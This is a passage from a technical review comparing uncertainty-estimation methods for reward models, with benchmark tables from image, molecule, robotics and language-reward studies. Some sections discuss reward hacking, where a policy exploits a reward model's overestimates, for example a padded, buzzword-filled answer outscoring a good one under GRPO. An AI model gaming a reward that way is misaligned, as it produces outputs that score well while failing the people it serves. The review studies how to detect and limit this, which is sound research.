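| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Variational | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
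| Variational, last layer | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Where calibration was still good, temperature scaling and dropout had a lower ECE than the ensemble. In the upper quartile, which reflects mostly heavy distortion, the ensemble's ECE was clearly lower. Temperature scaling corrects the average overconfidence on familiar images, but it applies the same constant to every input, so it cannot adjust for unfamiliar ones. The advertising task was to predict clicks, and Ovadia and colleagues created the shift by replacing some of the categorical entries with random ones. On this data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

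The last-layer methods barely improved calibration on CIFAR-10, probably because they rely on fixed features. On ImageNet, however, last-layer dropout lowered the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.071. These results matter for language reward models because *RewardUQ* also applies dropout just before the output.

Ovadia and colleagues also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. Like NLL, it distinguishes predictors A and B in the earlier example (0.21 for A, 0.17 for B). On ImageNet, dropout cut the single network's median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043 but slightly worsened its median Brier score, from 0.733 to 0.754. The probabilities were therefore better calibrated on average but less informative about individual images.

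The variational network's rank depended heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but by far the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or moved sideways. On the advertising data its ECE was 0.254, the worst of all methods, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. They warn that the order of methods on MNIST does not predict the order on other datasets. This is a problem because MNIST takes little compute and is therefore popular for trying out new methods.

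The text experiment most resembles language reward modeling, though its network was very small by today's standards. Ovadia and colleagues trained it to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups, then tested it on posts from ten others. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about the unfamiliar posts. The two last-layer methods made more high-confidence errors than the single network, especially on sentences from an entirely different source.

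Gaussian processes had a small part in the study. Ovadia and colleagues put an approximate one on top of a CIFAR-10 network, using 100 representative points per class instead of the full training set, and it did no better than the other last-layer methods. They found such models hard to train on ImageNet and on the 37 million advertising examples. Robotics researchers use exact Gaussian processes for rewards, with a few hundred episodes and two or three features, and these results are weak evidence about that setting.

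### Why accurate Bayesian averaging can do worse

Variational networks and dropout only approximate the posterior, but Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that the exact posterior copes worse with covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the correct label for each input stays the same. Like Foong and colleagues, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and they averaged the predictions of the sampled networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images this average was more than five percentage points more accurate than one network trained in the usual way. On heavily pixelated images the average was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the single network.

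In MNIST, for example, pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so the labels contain no information about the weight and its posterior is identical to its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the same weight to zero. If noise is added to a test image so that the border pixels are no longer black, they have no effect on the ordinary network, but each network sampled from the posterior multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

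Averaging many models cancels the random contributions if the models are linear, which is why the robot arm's height raised only the uncertainty and not the predicted reward. The contributions don't cancel in networks with ReLU units, because these units discard negative values. If the weight has a standard normal distribution and the pixel has value c, a unit's average output is about 0.4c instead of zero, and the later layers carry this error into the prediction. Gaussian process regression avoids it for the same reason as the linear model.

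Constant pixels are a special case of a problem that arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs has the same value in all the training data. In convolutional networks, the sum only has to be constant within small patches of the image. Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise reduced the Bayesian average's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

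Small training sets leave more directions without any variation, so the problem should also appear there without a deliberate shift. It did in a fully connected network on MNIST:

| Training images | Ordinary network | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

A reward predictor trained on a few hundred labels may well fall in the upper rows of this table, especially if its inputs have thousands of dimensions.

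An ensemble avoids the loss of accuracy because each member is an ordinary network that has learned to ignore the constant directions. Dropout also stays close to ordinary training. But as in the robot example, weight decay also removes the disagreement between members that would signal a change in those inputs. Ignoring such inputs is right when they are noise at the edge of a digit, but it may be wrong for a feature that never varied among the labelled episodes, because the reward could depend on that feature and a policy is free to change it.

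The exact posterior is at least uncertain in such cases, which might make it preferable for a cautious policy. Izmailov and colleagues do not count this as an advantage for images, because a good predictor should not become so uncertain about a picture that people still recognise easily. On CIFAR-10, their Bayesian networks had better average ECE and likelihood across the distortions than a single network. Under heavy distortion, however, they were far behind ensembles, and for strong pixelation and impulse noise they were also worse than the single network.

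One experiment by Izmailov and colleagues resembles an exploited reward error more closely than noise does. In the training images, ten added pixels revealed the correct digit, and in the test images this clue was missing. A reward predictor that has learned to score length instead of quality relies on such a clue. With a convolutional network, the single model classified 48.6 per cent of test images correctly, the Bayesian average 64.3 per cent and the ensemble 73.0 per cent. With a fully connected network, the three were within about two points of each other, and the Bayesian average was best. Izmailov and colleagues also designed a prior with little variance in directions where the training data barely vary. It made the Bayesian average much more robust to noise but did not help with the missing clue.

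### Small datasets and a test of the ranking

Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, used 22 datasets of measured drug properties, each containing between 475 and 13,094 compounds. These are closer in size to reward datasets than photograph collections are, which have tens of thousands of labels or more. To create a shift, they grouped similar molecules and kept each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. They repeated this with ten groupings, five random seeds and five test folds, so each method's result on a dataset averages 250 scores.

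The eleven methods were LightGBM (a program for boosted decision trees), five kinds of single network, and an ensemble of ten networks of each kind. The single networks included a last-layer Laplace approximation and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. Fredsgaard and colleagues recalibrated every method on molecules held out from training. They measured predictive performance on all 22 datasets, the Brier score on the 13 with yes-or-no labels, and the interval score on the nine with numerical labels. The interval score is the width of a 90 per cent interval plus a penalty for every value that falls outside it.

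The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best. An asterisk marks a method whose rank differed significantly from that of the best method, the ensemble of dropout networks, after correction for 55 pairwise comparisons.

| Method | Performance | Brier score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 6.36* | 4.23 | 3.56 |
| Single network | 8.70* | 8.38* | 10.33* |
| Dropout | 7.91* | 7.69 | 5.67 |
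| SWAG | 7.32* | 7.38 | 7.78* |
| Laplace, last layer | 8.16* | 9.23* | 9.22* |
| Variational, last layer | 8.82* | 6.46 | 8.33* |
| Ensemble of single networks | 4.20 | 4.54 | 6.00 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 2.73 | 3.54 | 2.67 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 3.86 | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Ensemble of Laplace networks | 3.20 | 5.46 | 3.44 |
| Ensemble of variational last layers | 4.73 | 3.62 | 4.00 |

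For predictive performance, all five ensembles were in the leading group and every other method was outside it. For the quality of the probabilities, only the plain single network and the Laplace approximation were significantly worse than the leader. When Fredsgaard and colleagues combined ten Laplace networks, their rank on the interval score improved from 9.22 to 3.44, so averaging seems to have contributed more than the approximation itself. It is unclear whether using a Bayesian method inside the ensemble improves on plain members. The ranks suggest that dropout does, but the difference was not significant, and the test has little power with only nine datasets.

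LightGBM had the third-best average rank on interval score, although its intervals had the same width for every molecule on the scale used in training. Its rank came entirely from accurate predictions and a well-chosen constant width. A predictor can therefore produce good intervals on average even if its uncertainty would be useless in r − λu.

Fredsgaard and colleagues also found that a study with one test fold and one seed would have ranked the same method first as theirs did in 37 per cent of cases for predictive performance, 20 per cent for the Brier score and 39 per cent for the interval score. They did not include a Gaussian process, although datasets of a few hundred compounds are small enough for an exact one.

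### Robots in unfamiliar scenes

In robotics, the uncertainty is often about the action. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned the same pretrained policy twice and used the disagreement between the two copies as a measure of uncertainty. These policies start from random noise and move it step by step towards an action. The proposed score compares the directions in which the two copies would move the same intermediate point.

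Römer and colleagues checked whether a policy failed more often where uncertainty was higher across ten simulated household tasks. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that success always fell as uncertainty rose. Their uncertainty score reached correlations of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three different policies. When uncertainty was measured by comparing only finished actions, drawn independently from the two copies, the correlations were 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12. There are often several good ways to pick up a bowl, so finished actions can differ even when both copies have learned the task well. This variety is closer to aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty, and how much of it enters the score depends on how disagreement is measured.

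They then used the score to predict failures while a real robot worked with unfamiliar objects in the background. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. It was 0.73 with two copies and 0.78 with four. A variant that needed less computation replaced the second trained copy with a version of the first whose weights had been disturbed by random noise. It reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for two trained copies using the same reduced amount of computation.

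Two rival detectors raised an alarm whenever the robot's observations looked unlike the training data. Across the simulated and real tests, they raised no alarm in 58 and 54 per cent of successful runs, compared with 81 per cent for the ensemble. Many unfamiliar scenes were harmless. A reward penalty based only on distance from the labelled episodes has the same weakness, because it discourages good behaviour that is new.

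### The size of the ensemble advantage

Ensembles were in the leading group on most datasets, but their margin varied widely. On ImageNet the upper-quartile ECE was 0.053 for the ensemble, 0.109 for dropout and 0.164 for the single network. On the advertising data the ensemble's median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the single network's 0.097, and dropout's was lower than both at 0.085. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score there, at 0.366 against 0.373 for dropout, but it lost its lead when more than 60 per cent of the categorical entries were random.

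More parameters alone do not explain the ensembles' advantage. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their single and dropout networks and saw no improvement under medium or heavy shift. They also found that ensembles of five gave most of the benefit, with small further gains up to 50 members, which is encouraging for reward models too large to train many times.

Even a leading method can be badly overconfident. In another of their tests, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA were given sequences from those classes and from 60 unknown ones. The ensemble did best, yet fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions to which it assigned a probability of at least 0.9 were correct.

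## Language reward models compared on accuracy and calibration

Ensembles ranked first or nearly first in most of the benchmarks on photographs, text and molecules, but they have no such lead among language reward models. *RewardUQ*, the broadest comparison so far, tested two kinds of ensemble against dropout and a Laplace approximation. The best method varied with the training data and the size of the language model, and the choice of initial language model mattered more than the choice of method.

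Most earlier studies tested only one method and judged it by the policy it produced. When such a policy performs well, it is hard to tell whether the uncertainty estimates or some other part of the training made the difference. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by testing the predictors alone.

### Four methods on the same comparisons

Each method outputs a reward r and an uncertainty u for every response. *RewardUQ* turns them into an interval from r − cu to r + cu, where c is a fixed factor.

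| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest language model | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on frozen features | 32 billion parameters | 2 |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 low-rank adapters | 4 billion | not stated |
| Dropout | 20 random masks on a DPO-trained model | 4 billion | 2 |
| Laplace head | Curvature of the loss for one linear layer on frozen features | 32 billion | 0.5 |

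The dropout method takes its reward from a language model trained on the comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO):

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

π, π₀ and β have the same meanings as in the KL penalty. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two responses to the same prompt.

The training data were three preference datasets: UltraFeedback with about 62,000 comparisons, a Skywork set with 77,000 and the Tulu 3 mixture with 273,000. The test was RewardBench, a public benchmark covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench has its own prompts and responses, so the test involves some dataset shift, but nobody has optimised a policy against the predictors.

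Training started from either Qwen 3 or Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Qwen 3 is a general-purpose family of language models, tested here at sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are Qwen 3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

### Confident errors and the ranking score

Suppose response A has a reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and response B has a reward of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.4. With c = 2, the intervals run from 1 to 3 and from −0.8 to 0.8. They do not overlap, so the preference for A counts as confident. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(2) = 0.88. The ends of the intervals bound this probability between σ(1 − 0.8) = 0.55 and σ(3 + 0.8) = 0.98. A preference is confident exactly when the lower bound on its probability exceeds 0.5.

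The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all comparisons in which the predictor is confident and right. The confident-false rate (CF) is the share in which it is confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* combines them with the accuracy a into a ranking score:

RS = CT / (a + α(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + αa)

The constant α sets how much accuracy affects the score. At α = 0, the score compares only the share of right answers that are confident with the share of wrong answers that are, so two predictors with very different accuracy can get the same score. At α = 1, the score is CT − CF. The published rankings use α = 0.2.

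Take an invented predictor that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident in 50 of those and in 5 of its 20 errors. Its score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.46. The other rows of this table vary the case:

| Predictor | Right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 50 | 5 | 0.46 |
| Same rewards, narrower intervals | 80 | 70 | 12 | 0.50 |
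| Same rewards, intervals of zero width | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| More accurate, intervals of zero width | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.62 |

Narrowing the intervals more than doubles the confident errors but still raises the score, because at this accuracy about 2.3 more confident right answers offset each additional confident error. That trade-off may be acceptable for selecting reliable training data, but it is a poor one for training a policy against the predictor, because optimisation pushes the policy towards the confident errors. The last row has the highest score with no uncertainty estimate, so a high ranking score can come from accuracy alone.

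### No method leads throughout

The Laplace head had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed the head ensemble on UltraFeedback, so *RewardUQ* recommends neither. The Laplace head's performance is still notable because the method is the simplest of the four and trains only one linear layer.

The two methods that use frozen features, the Laplace head and the head ensemble, depended strongly on the starting model. They did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which can adjust the features, when starting from a general-purpose Qwen 3 model, but improved a great deal when starting from a Skywork model. The Skywork models had higher accuracy and higher CT throughout. Accuracy explains only part of the improvement in ranking score, because the balance between confident right answers and confident errors also improved.

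This fits the earlier robot example, in which no method could give different rewards to two episodes with the same features. Reward training gives the language model features that separate good responses from bad ones, which a small head can then use. But the head's uncertainty reflects only the comparisons used to fit the head, not the 26 million pairs used to learn the features. Only the final layer of such a predictor is learned from few labels.

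The ranking score improved less and less as the language models grew. Accuracy rose or levelled off with size, but CF fell more slowly than CT rose, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. The small models gave mostly probabilities close to 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in the few cases where they were more certain.

The methods differed little in calibration. The *RewardUQ* project page reports an ECE below 0.10 for all of them. A second measure, the expected bound calibration error, applies to the intervals. It groups comparisons by their lower bound and counts an error only where the bound was too high. For example, a group with an average lower bound of 0.55 contributes an error of 0.05 if annotators preferred the response in 50 per cent of cases, and nothing if they preferred it in 60 per cent. This error was typically below 0.04 but rose sharply for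 the head ensemble on the general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, and *RewardUQ* suggests overfitting as the cause. The same configuration also had a poor ranking score.

### How far the design shapes the ranking

The calibration errors are similar partly because of how *RewardUQ* chose each method's settings. It tried a grid of settings for each method, such as learning rates and dropout rates, and kept only those with an ECE of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01 on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. It then picked the remaining setting with the best ranking score. The similar errors therefore show that an engineer can tune each method to be reasonably calibrated, but not which method would be calibrated without tuning.

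The limits also do little to protect against narrow intervals. Because every comparison enters the calibration measures in both orders, A against B and B against A, intervals of zero width give a bound error of exactly half the ECE. A predictor with an ECE of 0.02 and no uncertainty estimate would therefore pass both limits. Extremely wide intervals push every lower bound towards zero, which removes the bound error, but then no comparison counts as confident and the ranking score is zero.

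A greater difficulty is the factor c, which was 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but 0.5 for the Laplace head. *RewardUQ* doesn't explain the difference. Multiplying every u by four doesn't change the order of the responses from least to most uncertain, but it does change CT, CF and the ranking score, as the first two rows of the invented example show. In a penalty r − λu, c wouldn't matter because the engineer would tune λ anyway. The Laplace head's lead could therefore reflect a well-chosen width as much as better estimates of which rewards are uncertain. Scoring every method over a range of widths would distinguish the two explanations.

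All the tuning used UltraFeedback, the training set on which the head ensemble beat the Laplace head. The Laplace head has two settings to tune and the head ensemble has three, so the Laplace head's performance may drop less when the data change. This is a guess, but it would explain why the order reversed on the other two training sets. Oddly, for three of the ten starting models, the search selected a head ensemble without the penalty that centres the rewards on zero, although *RewardUQ* calls that penalty crucial. Perhaps small heads trained for a single pass over the data do not drift far apart without it.

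*RewardUQ* omits two of the five families, Gaussian processes and variational networks. It also leaves out policy training on the grounds that PPO and DPO bring in too many other influences, which is reasonable for a first comparison. Coste et al. and Yang et al. did test ensembles and Laplace models with best-of-n, and Coste et al. also used PPO.

### An early ensemble with uninformative disagreement

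Gleave and Irving (2022) had already reported a negative result involving the effect of the starting model in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained a bootstrapped ensemble whose members all began from one pretrained language model, with different random weights only in the final layer. A bootstrap resample of the same size as the original data contains about 63 per cent of the distinct comparisons.

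The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement between its members correlated only weakly with the errors. These findings are compatible. For example, an ensemble of identical copies of predictor A, which gave 0.7 every time and was right 70 per cent of the time, would have an ECE of zero and no disagreement, so a penalty on u would not change its scores.

Gleave and Irving tried to reduce the number of labels needed by having annotators label the comparisons on which the ensemble members disagreed, but this did no better than choosing comparisons at random. They suspect that fine-tuning from a single model left the members too similar, and suggest pretraining several language models instead, which takes far more compute than training several heads. The method of selecting comparisons may also have contributed. Simple selection rules score each candidate separately,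 as if the predictor could be updated after every label. In practice annotators receive large batches, and a batch chosen this way can contain many nearly identical comparisons.

Both ensembles in *RewardUQ* also start from a common model. If that makes their members similar, it is less surprising that a single linear head with a Laplace approximation could match them. *RewardUQ* does not report how strongly u correlates with the error, so its results can't be compared directly with the 2022 result.

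### Conformal intervals and the most certain half

One way to avoid the problem of interval widths is to use only the order of the uncertainties, which doesn't change when every u is multiplied by the same constant. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted the test responses by u, kept the less uncertain half and measured the prediction error on that half.

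Their predictors learned numerical ratings instead of comparisons. The ratings measured helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall score in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. All methods used a small network on top of the same Llama 3 reward model. The table gives R² and mean squared error (MSE) on the half that each method kept. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions explain.

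| Method | HelpSteer R² | MSE | UltraFeedback R² | MSE | SafeRLHF R² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.563 | 1.481 | 0.850 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 | 0.607 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.881 | 0.110 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.462 | 0.476 | 0.710 | 0.491 | 0.905 | 0.103 |
| Normalising flow | 0.527 | 0.428 | 0.769 | 0.503 | 0.955 | 0.042 |
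| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.544 | 0.609 | 1.345 | 0.866 | 0.159 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.432 | 0.623 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.147 |
| CLEAR | 0.521 | 0.396 | 0.770 | 0.432 | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.794 | 0.383 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

A packed ensemble fits several small members into one network, and a normalising flow learns the full rating distribution. CLEAR combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining methods use conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals using held-out labels until they contain the true value at a chosen rate.

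The ordinary ensemble has a higher R² than dropout on all three datasets, but its mean squared error (MSE) is half of dropout's on UltraFeedback, about equal on HelpSteer and 50 per cent larger on SafeRLHF. Neither measure isolates the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because each method also makes its own predictions and keeps its own half of the data. On HelpSteer, dropout's MSE is 28 per cent lower than that of a random half, while R² is almost the same. Together, the MSE and R² imply that the ratings in dropout's half had a variance of 0.69, compared with 0.95 in a random half. Dropout mostly kept responses with similar ratings, on which any predictor makes smaller errors.

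In Pan and colleagues' table, a random half had a lower mean absolute error on SafeRLHF (0.206) than conformal quantile regression (0.305) or another conformal method that adapts to changing data (0.256). These results are exceptions to their claim that random selection consistently lags behind the methods with uncertainty estimates.

The paper's own method performed best. For each response, it predicts a series of quantiles of the rating, for example the values that the rating should fall below 5 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the time and so on. With 20 steps between quantiles, an interval meant to contain 90 per cent of ratings should span 18 of them. The method uses held-out labels to correct this number. For each of, say, 999 held-out responses, it starts from the narrowest block and counts how many neighbouring steps it takes to reach the true rating. It then takes the 900th smallest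 count. If that is 19, the predictor was overconfident, and all later intervals span 19 steps.

The coverage guarantee applies only to new responses from the same source as the held-out ones. A policy's responses move away from that source during training, and Pan and colleagues concede that severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. The width of the intervals is also a limited measure of uncertainty. It is based on quantiles, which describe how much ratings vary among similar responses. That variation is largely aleatoric uncertainty, and nothing in the training forces the intervals to widen for a kind of response that the labels never covered. The published results include neither the actual coverage of the intervals nor an ECE, so they don't test the abstract's claim of improved calibration.

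### A proposed use in training, without a policy result

The same paper's abstract also claims less reward hacking and better alignment of the trained model. However, the experiments test only reward prediction, so there are no policy results to compare with the table. The closing discussion leaves broader tests in policy training to future work.

The proposal concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that draws several responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards within the group. Pan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, and one padded with bold type and buzzwords gets 20. The group's mean reward is 9, so the good answer's standardised advantage is −0.15 and training makes it less likely. The padded answer's advantage is +1.66.

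Their remedy converts each interval's width into a noise variance and multiplies the advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this response)

where the signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise is 25.75, which leaves a signal variance of about 18. Standardised by the signal alone and then multiplied by its weight of 0.15, the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer's goes from −0.15 to −0.22. The rule still subtracts the plain mean of the group, and the padded answer has already pulled that mean up to 9. In this example the policy would learn less from the exploited error and would still move away from the good answer. A mean that gave uncertain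 rewards less weight would deal with that.

### A variational reward model that learns from examples in its prompt

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, do train policies. Their predictor takes a few example comparisons as input before it scores a response, so a user can change its standard of quality without retraining. It is variational, but unlike the mean-field networks described earlier, it keeps its weights fixed and puts a distribution on the preference probability.

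For each response, the predictor outputs a utility v and a confidence s. The sigmoid of the difference between two utilities is the mean preference probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The two confidences determine τ, which sets how tightly a Beta distribution (a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) clusters around that mean. Training rewards the predictor for giving the preferred response a high probability and penalizes it for moving away from a uniform distribution. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt.

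Hong and colleagues derive the distribution that minimises this loss for a single comparison. It matches the result of starting from a uniform distribution and observing N/λ votes for the preferred response and none against. With eight examples (N = 8) and λ = 0.1, there are 80 votes and the mean probability is 81/82, or 0.99. At λ = 0.5, there are 16 votes and the mean is 0.94. The target is identical for every training comparison with the same N, however unusual its content. A trained network won't match this target everywhere, and its errors may carry some information, but the loss has no term that lowers confidence on unfamiliar responses.

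The paper presents the finite optimum as a guarantee against over-optimisation of the reward model, where over-optimisation means that preference probabilities climb to 1 during training. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that searches for the reward model's overestimates.

The paper's ECE figures also need care, because Hong and colleagues define ECE differently from the usual calibration error. They reversed a fraction of the example preferences, from none to all in steps of a tenth, and measured the fraction of new pairs on which the predictor followed the reversed standard. Their ECE, the average gap between these two fractions, fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64. If 30 per cent of preferences are reversed, a predictor that gives the reversed preference a probability of 0.3 on every pair is calibrated in the usual sense, but it would follow the original standard every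 time and so have a gap of 0.3 on their measure.

In a separate experiment on SafeRLHF, the improvement came from the penalty for departing from the uniform distribution. With 32 examples, the gap was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry predictor trained with examples in its prompt and 0.25 for the Beta version without the penalty. With the penalty, the gap fell to 0.14 at a fixed weight and 0.10 at a weight that shrinks with N. Accuracy improved less. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, the predictor reached 70.8 per cent with 64 examples, about the same as the 70.2 per cent of a Bradley–Terry model that saw no examples.

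Hong and colleagues tested the predictor in policy training by using GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. They compared three learned rewards with a verifier that checks the final answer. The correlations come from responses the model wrote before training, and the accuracies come from MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Reward | Correlation with correctness | Policy's accuracy |
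|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.2% |
| Verifier | – | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.663 | 51.4% |
| Variational, λ = 0.5 | 0.685 | 50.2% |
| Variational, λ = 0.1 | 0.691 | 53.8% |

The version with λ = 0.5 tracked correctness more closely than the Bradley–Terry model but produced a slightly worse policy. Sampling error on 500 problems is about 2.2 percentage points for each accuracy, so a gap of 1.2 points is within sampling error, and even the best version led Bradley–Terry by only 12 problems. The models also differed in other ways, since the Bradley–Terry predictor was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while the variational one was a Qwen model with 4 billion that was given eight worked examples of correct and incorrect reasoning.

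The reward in these runs was v multiplied by a positive function of s, which Hong and colleagues call a heuristic. The rule isn't pessimistic, because uncertainty raises the reward when v is negative. With v = −2, a confident response with a multiplier of 3 gets −6, while an uncertain one with a multiplier of 0.5 gets −1. The zero point of v is arbitrary, as in any Bradley–Terry model, so adding a constant to all utilities could change the order of the rewards.

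### The missing comparison of all five families

No published study appears to have tested Gaussian processes, Laplace approximations, variational networks, dropout and ensembles on the same reward data. Pan and colleagues list a network with a variational last layer among their baselines, but their table has no row for it. Hong and colleagues did not test their model against any of the other families. Shin and colleagues compared ensembles only with dropout.

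*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) comes closest to a comparison with a proper posterior. An appendix tests a fully Bayesian method against dropout and an ensemble of five networks, each trained on different snippets of ranked demonstrations. To estimate the uncertainty about a policy, every network in the ensemble scores 100 runs of it. The spread of these scores includes both disagreement between networks and ordinary variation between runs, and more labels would reduce only the disagreement.

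Computing requirements explain part of the gap. A Gaussian process that learns from comparisons as Bıyık and colleagues describe would need a matrix with 124,000 rows and columns for the 62,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, or about 123 gigabytes at double precision. With 1,000 comparisons, the matrix has only 2,000 rows and fits easily on a laptop. Testing all five families on frozen language-model features would therefore take little computation when labels are few, which is also when epistemic uncertainty should matter most.

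## Choosing which episodes to label, and the policies that result

An uncertainty estimate can guide the choice of what to label next, even before any policy exists. In active learning, an acquisition function scores every unlabelled candidate. The expert labels the highest-scoring one, the predictor trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. Adding labels where the predictor is wrong should leave fewer overestimates for a policy to exploit. Gleave and Irving saw no gain over random choice when they tried this with language reward models. Other researchers have had more success, and some judged the labels by the resulting policy.

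### Disagreement and information gain

Suppose an ensemble of seven networks is used to decide whether a comparison of episodes A and B is worth an expert's time. Shin and colleagues use a voting rule from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. If a fraction p of the networks score A higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p). A vote of four to three gives 4/7 × 3/7 = 0.24, a vote of six to one gives 0.12, and a unanimous vote gives zero.

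The votes ignore how sure each network is. Information gain uses each network's probability q that the expert will prefer A:

gain = H(average q) − average H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

H is the entropy of the answer, which is 1 bit at q = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. For the legal memos in the earlier example, one predictor gave 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit and each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain from the expert's answer would be 0.53 bits. For the poems, both predictors gave 0.5, so the gain is zero because either answer would be equally likely whichever predictor was right.

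Disagreement and information gain can rank the same questions very differently. If two networks give A probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their votes split and disagreement reaches its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain is only 0.0003 bits. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.6, both networks vote for A, so disagreement is zero, but the gain is 0.21 bits.

The second term of the formula also favours questions that people can answer, because a pair scores well only if each network on its own predicts a clear answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a search for informative questions can otherwise produce unnatural ones, such as a comparison between a very bad episode and an irrelevant one.

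### Tasks that do not need a learned reward

Shin and colleagues compared ensembles with dropout by evaluating the final policies. Their method selects pairs of short segments from recorded episodes, and an expert indicates which segment in each pair is better. The predictor then assigns a reward to every recorded step, and an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns only from recordings, trains the policy on those rewards. In the main experiments, a program replaced the expert and always preferred the segment with the higher true return.

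Before comparing reward predictors, Shin and colleagues checked whether the tasks needed them. In 17 tasks from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline learning, they replaced every true reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward. They then measured the drop in the policy's score as a fraction of the gap between the score with true rewards and the lowest of the scores from zero rewards, average rewards and a random policy.

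In 12 of the 17 tasks the loss was below the 20 per cent threshold, and in six of those it was zero. On one set of recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the policy scored 1,152 when trained with the true rewards and 1,193 with a constant reward. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so good recordings can produce a good policy whatever the rewards are.

That left five tasks suitable for testing a reward predictor. The loss was 87 and 86 per cent in two mazes, 58 per cent in a simulation of merging motorway traffic, 25 per cent in a kitchen with a robot arm, and almost exactly 20 per cent for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with recordings of random movement.

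### Ensembles and dropout compared by the final policy

The ensemble had seven networks, and the dropout predictor ran one network 30 times. In the small maze, the predictor started with 5 random comparisons and the expert answered one more in each of 5 rounds, for a total of 10 labels. The total was 15 in the medium maze and 200 for HalfCheetah. The table gives the scores on the five selected tasks, averaged over three random seeds. A policy trained on the true rewards would score 100, and a random policy would score 0.

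| Task | Ensemble, disagreement | Dropout, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, information gain | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 93.5 | 88.0 | 89.2 | 61.3 | 78.2 |
| Medium maze | 86.4 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 44.4 | 71.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 113.7 | 84.4 | 100.6 | 91.7 | 96.1 |
| Motorway merge (Flow-Merge) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 92.1 | 84.2 | 110.1 |
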